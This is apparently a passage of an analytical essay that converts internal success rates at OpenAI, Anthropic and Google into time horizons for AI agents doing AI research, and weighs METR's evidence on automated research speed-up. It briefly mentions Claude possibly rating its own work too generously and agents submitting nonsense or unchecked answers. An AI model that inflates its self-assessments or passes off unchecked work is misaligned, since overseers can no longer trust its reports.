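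The November figures show how large this effect could be. If agents only monitored training runs and wrote inference code, with success rates fixed at 79% and 25% respectively, an increase in monitoring from 20% to 50% of tasks would raise the overall rate from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. The real mix of tasks is far more varied, but monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. OpenAI could largely determine whether the agents themselves had improved by giving the October agents a fixed sample of tasks from March.

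People outside the labs also step in more often when the work is harder. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of their requests, the scientists followed up by asking ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request required more scientific expertise. Most of the requests were for help with reading and writing rather than multi-hour assignments, so the one-third figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

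### Turning the percentages into a time horizon

Two success rates are enough to fit METR's logistic curve. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is 5.7 hours. In October, the odds of success were

0.46 / 0.54 ≈ 0.85 at 2.8 hours

0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54 at 5.7 hours

so doubling the length of a task cut the odds by a little over a third, close to the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. Solving for the two horizons, and doing the same for March, gives the following estimates.

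| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are much less certain because they come from extending the curve well below two hours. If agents had succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. At 37%, it would have been less than ten minutes. As on METR's curve, better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Either change would hardly move the 50% horizon.

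On OpenAI's own work, then, agents had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues measured on benchmark tasks. The same curve predicts unassisted success on about 17% of three-day tasks and 13% of week-long ones. OpenAI's intern can therefore sometimes finish a task of a few days on its own, but a researcher who delegated one in October should have expected to step in.

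If the 50% horizon kept doubling every five months, it would reach about 23 hours, or three working days, by March 2028, OpenAI's date for an automated researcher. Half of the tasks that long would still fail or need help. OpenAI presumably expects faster progress or has a lower standard.

### Anthropic's share of the work

Anthropic instead estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, so a 40-hour task counts forty times as much as a one-hour task. It also relies partly on ratings by Claude, which may rate its own work too generously.

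Anthropic's 26% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Anthropic's figure is a share of all research and development, including work that nobody gave to an agent, and it allows for help. OpenAI's is a success rate without help on tasks that people chose to delegate. A company could raise its score on Anthropic's measure by delegating more, even if its agents needed as much supervision as before.

Anthropic describes a case in which Claude diagnosed a fault in a data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. Under the rule for clarifying questions, Claude would still count as working alone, because it raised the question itself and the engineer's answer only stated a preference.

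Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who worked on the shadow evaluations, points out that Anthropic's chart also has a higher level of automation, Level 5, and that Anthropic estimated the share of Claude's work at that level was still 0%. He finds the definition of Level 5 somewhat unclear but thinks it means full autonomy on individual tasks.

He also argues that automating every task wouldn't automate the research. Agents can do any work that people understand well enough to write down as a task, but people still do the work between tasks, such as noticing that two projects have started to contradict each other. This work is essential but hard to formalise, and success rates on delegated tasks don't measure it.

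### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

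The terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that information had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. METR was also free to publish its broadest conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

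The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined benchmark score. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, and o3 scored about 147 in April 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

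METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but a plausible rival explanation is the adoption of reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when agents were too weak to have been the cause. The likely cause was this kind of training. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 and one of similar size in late 2025, so Anthropic may have gone through the same change a year later.

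METR accepts that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It also had interviews and internal data that nostalgebraist didn't have. But the public scores alone fit his explanation about as well as METR's.

Even if METR is right, faster progress doesn't show that agents work alone. A researcher who runs five agents and has to step in twice a day for each may still get twice as much done. So the doubling at Anthropic is compatible with the intervention rates at OpenAI, and it isn't evidence that agents have met Amodei's requirement.

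Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this acceleration over the next year. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

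### Benchmark projections and internal work

Google has begun to publish data of this kind too, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam set these figures and OpenAI's against his 26.7-hour projection for the best model available on September 1. He got it by converting ECI scores into METR time horizons, which gives a horizon even for models that METR hasn't tested. The projection is 133 times OpenAI's internal 80% horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons must be

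26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 12 minutes at OpenAI

26.7 hours / 177 ≈ 9 minutes at Google

The 12 minutes is reasonably close to the 16 minutes implied by OpenAI's October success rates. The 26.7 hours is doubtful, since METR's November measurement implies an 80% horizon of only three to nine hours for the best public models.

Naam's 33- and 41-fold ratios are fairer because they compare each company's internal figure with the projected horizon of its own models. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the projected horizons are about 6.6 hours for OpenAI and 6.2 for Google. Both are within the range that METR's measurement implies.

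The gap also depends on the success rate. At 50%, it is about twelvefold, based on METR's 27 hours and the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's figures. Adjusting a forecast to reflect real research work therefore requires a much smaller correction for a 50% target than for an 80% one.

Naam replies to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be a poor guide to time horizons. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months while the ECI rises by 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about four points. Epoch AI's 90% range for a single model is often about five points wide, so uncertainty in the score alone could change a projected horizon by a factor of about two. Converting the score to a horizon adds more error, especially for models stronger than any METR has measured. But an error of a factor of two or even four would leave most of a 33-fold gap, and using METR's measurements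 directly also leaves a large gap.

The ECI may also be misleading because it mainly covers work that is easy to score. Epoch AI cautions that progress on tasks whose answers are harder to verify may have sped up less than its measures suggest. This is a good reason not to use the index to forecast research, and it supports Naam's conclusion.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so that figures from OpenAI and Google understate what the best agents can do. This has some force against the 133-fold figure, which compares OpenAI's internal results with the best model from any company, but much less against the 33- and 41-fold figures, which compare each company with itself. Anthropic hasn't published comparable success rates, and Naam urges it to. But if its agents could finish 80% of three-day research tasks alone, Claude would probably have led far more than 26% of the company's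 work in August, and Level 5 would probably be above zero.

The last and strongest objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make a method work that never will. The agent is then counted as failing at something nobody could have done. METR removes broken tasks from its suite, but nobody screens a researcher's requests in this way.

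Even a modest share of impossible tasks would badly distort the 80% horizon, much as a few broken tasks would ruin a 99% horizon. The table shows the results of removing impossible tasks from OpenAI's October figures and refitting the curve, assuming such tasks are equally common at every length.

| Share of tasks that nobody could do | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
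| 15% | 3.5 hours | 34 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 1.3 hours |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would be almost five times as long as the estimate from the raw figures. It would still be well short of the three to nine hours implied by METR's measurement, so impossible tasks could explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. They might also help explain why the 80% horizon barely moved between March and October while the 50% horizon more than doubled, since even better agents can't do impossible tasks.

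OpenAI could measure the share directly by giving skilled researchers a random sample of the tasks that agents failed. If the researchers finished nearly all of them, the short horizons would reflect the agents' limits. If the researchers often failed too, the 80% figures would be a poor measure of what agents can do. The researchers' times would also replace the two bands' time estimates, which no one has yet checked against measured times.

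## Judging whether long software tasks stand in for long research projects

At OpenAI, agents could finish about half of two-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, while the best public models could finish half of METR's 27-hour software tasks. Software horizons clearly don't carry over to research hour for hour, but they could still be a useful guide if the two rise together. Anyone who forecasts research from METR's graph relies on three premises:

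1. The time a person needs for a task captures how hard it is for an agent.
2. The skills that let agents finish longer software tasks also let them finish longer research tasks.
3. Research horizons grow as fast as software horizons, so the ratio between them stays about the same.

All three could be true even if agents are far worse at research than at software. Forecasts for research would then be later by a fixed amount. But if the ratio keeps growing, METR's graph can't be used to forecast any date for research.

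### Length and difficulty

On METR's own tasks, length predicts difficulty well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human completion time explained about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

The relationship between task length and failure is weaker elsewhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a July 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, treats a time horizon as meaningless if doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28% for most models. On METR's software tasks, a doubling typically raised them by about 80%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so each doubling in length raised its odds of failure by only about 15%. METR suspects that questions about long videos take no more steps to answer than questions about short ones.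 Fithian also cites a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

The length of a research project is probably only a partial guide to how hard it is for an AI. A longer project usually has more steps, but researchers also spend time searching for an idea, which a model might find in an hour or never. An AI model settled a question about points in a plane that had been open for 80 years, yet agents made almost no progress when Epoch AI asked them for a better post-training method. If we ranked these two problems by how long they take people, we would probably rank the geometry problem as harder, even though AI did better on it.

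OpenAI's internal figures show that length matters in real research work too. Doubling a task's length cut the odds of success by a little over a third, but the kind of work mattered much more. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code, an 11-fold difference in the odds. A task would have to become nearly 40 times as long for its odds of success to fall that much. Some of the difference may still come from length, because the inference tasks could have been longer.

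### Which skills carry over

Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and to better reasoning, tool use and adaptation to mistakes. A researcher needs all of these. In the failed runs they examined, an older version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 cases, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. This kind of progress seems to extend to research, since agents handled all the engineering on two research projects in the 2026 shadow evaluations.

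Other skills may not improve along with these. An agent can learn to stop repeating itself, for example, without learning when to keep going. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early and submitting either nonsense or an unchecked answer, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The comparison is a little unfair to o1 because it was failing at harder tasks.

Models are also easier to train on software tasks, because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. In 500 hours of running time, a model could get 3,000 scores on ten-minute coding tasks but perhaps only one on a long research project.

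### Messiness

METR's messiness score counts how many of 16 features of real work a task has that clean test tasks lack. These include a novel situation, a limited resource that could run out and a need for real-time coordination. Two contractors and a researcher rated the tasks. METR's tasks averaged 3.2 points and none scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

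Each extra point put agents' success about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length predicted. A research paper scores 6 to 12 points more than the average METR task, so a linear trend would imply a loss of 47 to 96 percentage points. The trend can't stay linear that far, because success can't fall below zero.

Converting the penalty into task length gives a more sensible estimate. For an agent near 50% success, on a curve of METR's typical steepness, an 8-percentage-point drop is equivalent to making the task about 45% longer. The horizon for writing a paper would then be roughly 9 to 90 times shorter than for an average METR task. If software horizons double every 3.6 months and the gap stays constant, research horizons would be one to two years behind.

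The gap in success rates between messier and cleaner tasks seemed constant between 2023 and 2025. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points for both groups. This is encouraging, but the messier tasks weren't very messy, and a trend that holds at a messiness score of 6 could easily fail at 12. The measured effect of messiness may also be too large for today's models, because METR chose features that seemed to trouble the models of the time.

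### Passing tests and satisfying reviewers

METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result, as they do in research, than when automatic tests score it. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' fixes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software.

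Rejections on that scale can leave an agent with no 50% horizon. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 98% of the shortest tasks and reviewers reject half of the passing work at every length. Only 49% of its work on even those tasks is acceptable. Passing tests on longer tasks wouldn't give it a 50% horizon until the rejection rate fell.

Maintainers also reject people's work, so the agents' shortcomings don't explain every rejection. METR also limits its conclusion to agents that get no human feedback or further tuning. A round of comments might make many of the rejected fixes acceptable, but under the strict pass marks those comments would count as interventions.

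People outside a project may not be able to judge work on it reliably. When METR had people grade fixes to its own code, the maintainers' scores correlated at 88–91%, while the contractors' correlated at only 50–60%. Developers who want to train agents on research judgment would need graders who know the project well, and such graders are scarce.

### Context

METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, probably because they lacked context, meaning information that isn't in the instructions and that outside experts don't have.

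The underlying times suggest that the gap between contractors and maintainers is closer to a fixed number of minutes than a multiple of the maintainers' time. Kwa and colleagues give both times for four problems, and the contractors took between 64 and 93 minutes longer, whether the maintainer had needed 5 minutes or 20. Four problems are very few, and one contractor's fix still needed changes, but a fixed gap would also make sense if newcomers spend the extra time learning the code.

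The time a newcomer needs to learn a project matters less as tasks get longer. If learning it takes a month, a job that takes an insider one week would take the newcomer about five weeks, but a three-month job would take four months, only a third longer. At 3.6 months per doubling, an 18-fold gap delays a forecast by 15 months, while a gap of one third delays it by about six weeks.

This helps only if agents can learn a project as newcomers do. Kwa and colleagues found that agents often failed to look for information. When told that a local file explained how to use an interface, they typically guessed at the commands and opened the file only after an error. Much of the context in research, such as which experiments failed and why, also emerges during the work, so agents cannot learn it by reading at the start.

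### Other kinds of work

METR's 2025 comparison found horizons growing quickly in most fields, but from very different starting points.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

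METR found that computer use was about two years behind, which fits the idea of a constant gap. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months per doubling.

Self-driving doesn't fit the pattern, because its horizon doubles only every 20 months. At that rate a horizon grows by about half in a year, while one that doubles every four months grows eightfold, so the ratio between them becomes more than five times as large. Driving has little in common with research, but it was the only measure in the comparison that didn't come from a benchmark.

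Benchmarks may make progress look more uniform than it is. They nearly always take few resources to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning, and researchers may build them in fields where they expect progress soon. METR concluded that it didn't know how large the gap between benchmarks and real tasks was, or whether it was constant.

METR also points out that the date of full automation probably depends on the skills AI learns last. If AI quickly learned nine of the ten skills a project needs, a person would still have to do the work that requires the tenth.

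### What research adds

Every METR software task gives the agent a question that someone else has chosen. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Companies may have people make these decisions out of caution, so this doesn't prove that agents couldn't make them, but it does mean that hardly any data exist on how well they would. Amodei's requirement is less affected, because a smart employee usually gets a question from someone else.

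Feedback is also slower and harder to interpret in research. Kwa and colleagues found that two of the hardest tasks for their length required agents to work out a hidden function when they had to use tests sparingly. Researchers often have to limit their experiments in the same way, and their results also vary randomly. Suppose a new training method is truly one point better than the old one, and repeated runs of either method vary with a standard deviation of one point. If a researcher runs each method once, the worse one will come out ahead 24% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes six runs of each. A software test that gives the same result every time doesn't need these repeated runs.

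The same uncertainty makes it hard to know when to abandon an idea. Agents in the shadow evaluations usually gave up too soon, but an agent trained never to give up could spend three months on a hopeless idea.

Waiting for experiments also limits how much an agent's speed can help. If a project takes 500 hours of work and six weeks of computing, an agent ten times as fast as a person could finish the work in about two days but would still have to wait six weeks for the results. The wait makes small, quick experiments tempting, even when they are too weak to settle the question.

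### Breaking a project into short tasks

If large projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, as Cotra has suggested, an agent with a horizon shorter than three months might still complete a three-month project, provided it did each piece well and left good notes for the next session.

A hypothetical project tests whether removing near-duplicate text from a small language model's training data makes the model worse at recalling rare facts. The hours below are invented and add up to about three working months.

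| Step | Working hours | Can a program check the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Read earlier work and narrow the question | 60 | No |
| Write code that removes near-duplicates | 50 | Yes, by planting some |
| Build the training code and reproduce a published result | 80 | Yes |
| Decide what counts as a rare fact and what comparison is fair | 40 | No |
| Run the main experiments | 60 | Yes |
| Find out whether a surprising result is real | 90 | Partly |
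| Decide whether to continue, change direction or stop | 20 | No |
| Design and run follow-up experiments | 60 | Partly |
| Write the paper | 40 | Partly |

The argument is partly right, because no step takes longer than 90 hours. But a team of strangers couldn't divide up the whole project at the start. They could write the two pieces of code at the same time, and someone else could write up the finished results. The five steps from designing the comparison to the follow-up experiments depend on one another, and nobody knows what the follow-up experiments will be until the main results come in. By METR's definition of a task, those five steps are a single 270-hour task.

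Reducing the task from 500 hours to 270 brings the forecast forward by only about three months. If the horizon at 50% success starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 270 hours in about 12 months and 500 hours in about 15. If the project split cleanly, so that agents needed only a 90-hour horizon, the wait would be about six months. These figures are based on the assumption that research is no harder than software.

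Splitting a project also makes reliability more important. An agent that gets one attempt at each of the nine steps has to succeed at each about 93% of the time to have an even chance of finishing. Retries could make success nearly certain on the three checkable steps, and some teams can afford many retries. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. The other six steps involve judgment, and if the agent succeeded at each of them 80% of the time, it would complete the project only about one time in four.

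That calculation is too pessimistic if the agent can go back and correct mistakes. A careful check of a surprising result might expose an unfair comparison designed weeks earlier. But to find the mistake, the agent needs to know why it made the earlier choice, and notes often leave that out. Suppose one training run gives an odd result in the third week. The agent repeats it, gets a normal result and writes "repeated, fine". When the same oddity appears in the main results in the ninth week, a person who remembered the first case might see the connection, but an agent working from the notes would have no reason to look for one.

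Good notes can therefore replace a long memory only when the agent can predict which details will matter. It often can when it builds software to a fixed specification, but in research the important detail may be one that seemed trivial at the time.

### A constant gap or a widening one

The table collects the available evidence on whether the gap between METR's software tasks and other work is constant or widening. Each OpenAI figure is METR's best published horizon at the time divided by the horizon implied by OpenAI's success rates.

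| Comparison | Change in the gap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner and messier METR tasks | Roughly constant | Even the messier tasks were fairly clean |
| Software and computer use by sight | Roughly constant | Few benchmarks, all easy to score |
| METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified | Narrowed from nearly 8-fold to nothing | Human times for easy SWE-bench tasks were too short |
| Software and self-driving | Widening | Very different kind of work |
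| METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal work, at 50% success | 14-fold in March 2026, 12-fold in the autumn | Different models, and METR changed its suite |
| METR's tasks and OpenAI's internal work, at 80% success | 6-fold in March 2026, 11- to 33-fold in the autumn | Some internal tasks may be impossible |

The SWE-bench result is probably an artifact of underestimated task times. Annotators' estimates implied about 4 minutes for the easiest category of tasks, but METR's contractors averaged 33 minutes on the four they tried. Correcting those times would raise the weaker models' horizons on SWE-bench and remove much of the early gap.

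The OpenAI comparisons matter most because they concern real research work. At 50% success, they are consistent with a constant gap, since the fall from 14-fold to 12-fold is far too small to mean anything given how imprecise the horizons are. At 80%, the gap at least roughly doubled, so Naam is right that it is widening at the level he emphasises. He blames benchmarks that a machine can score, which select clear-cut tasks over messy ones. That explains why a gap exists, but not why it would widen only at 80%. The difference could arise because some of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible.

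The evidence therefore fits a constant gap between METR's horizon and the horizon for well-defined research tasks at 50% success. Dividing METR's horizon by about 12 gives a reasonable estimate of how long a research task OpenAI's agents can finish alone. By that estimate, they are a little over four doublings away from finishing 40-hour research tasks half the time. That would take 15 months at METR's current rate, or 21 months at the five-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's own figures. No fixed ratio works at 80% success. Nobody has measured a horizon for whole projects, in which the agent also chooses the experiments and decides when to give up, so neither the gap nor the trend can be estimated for them.
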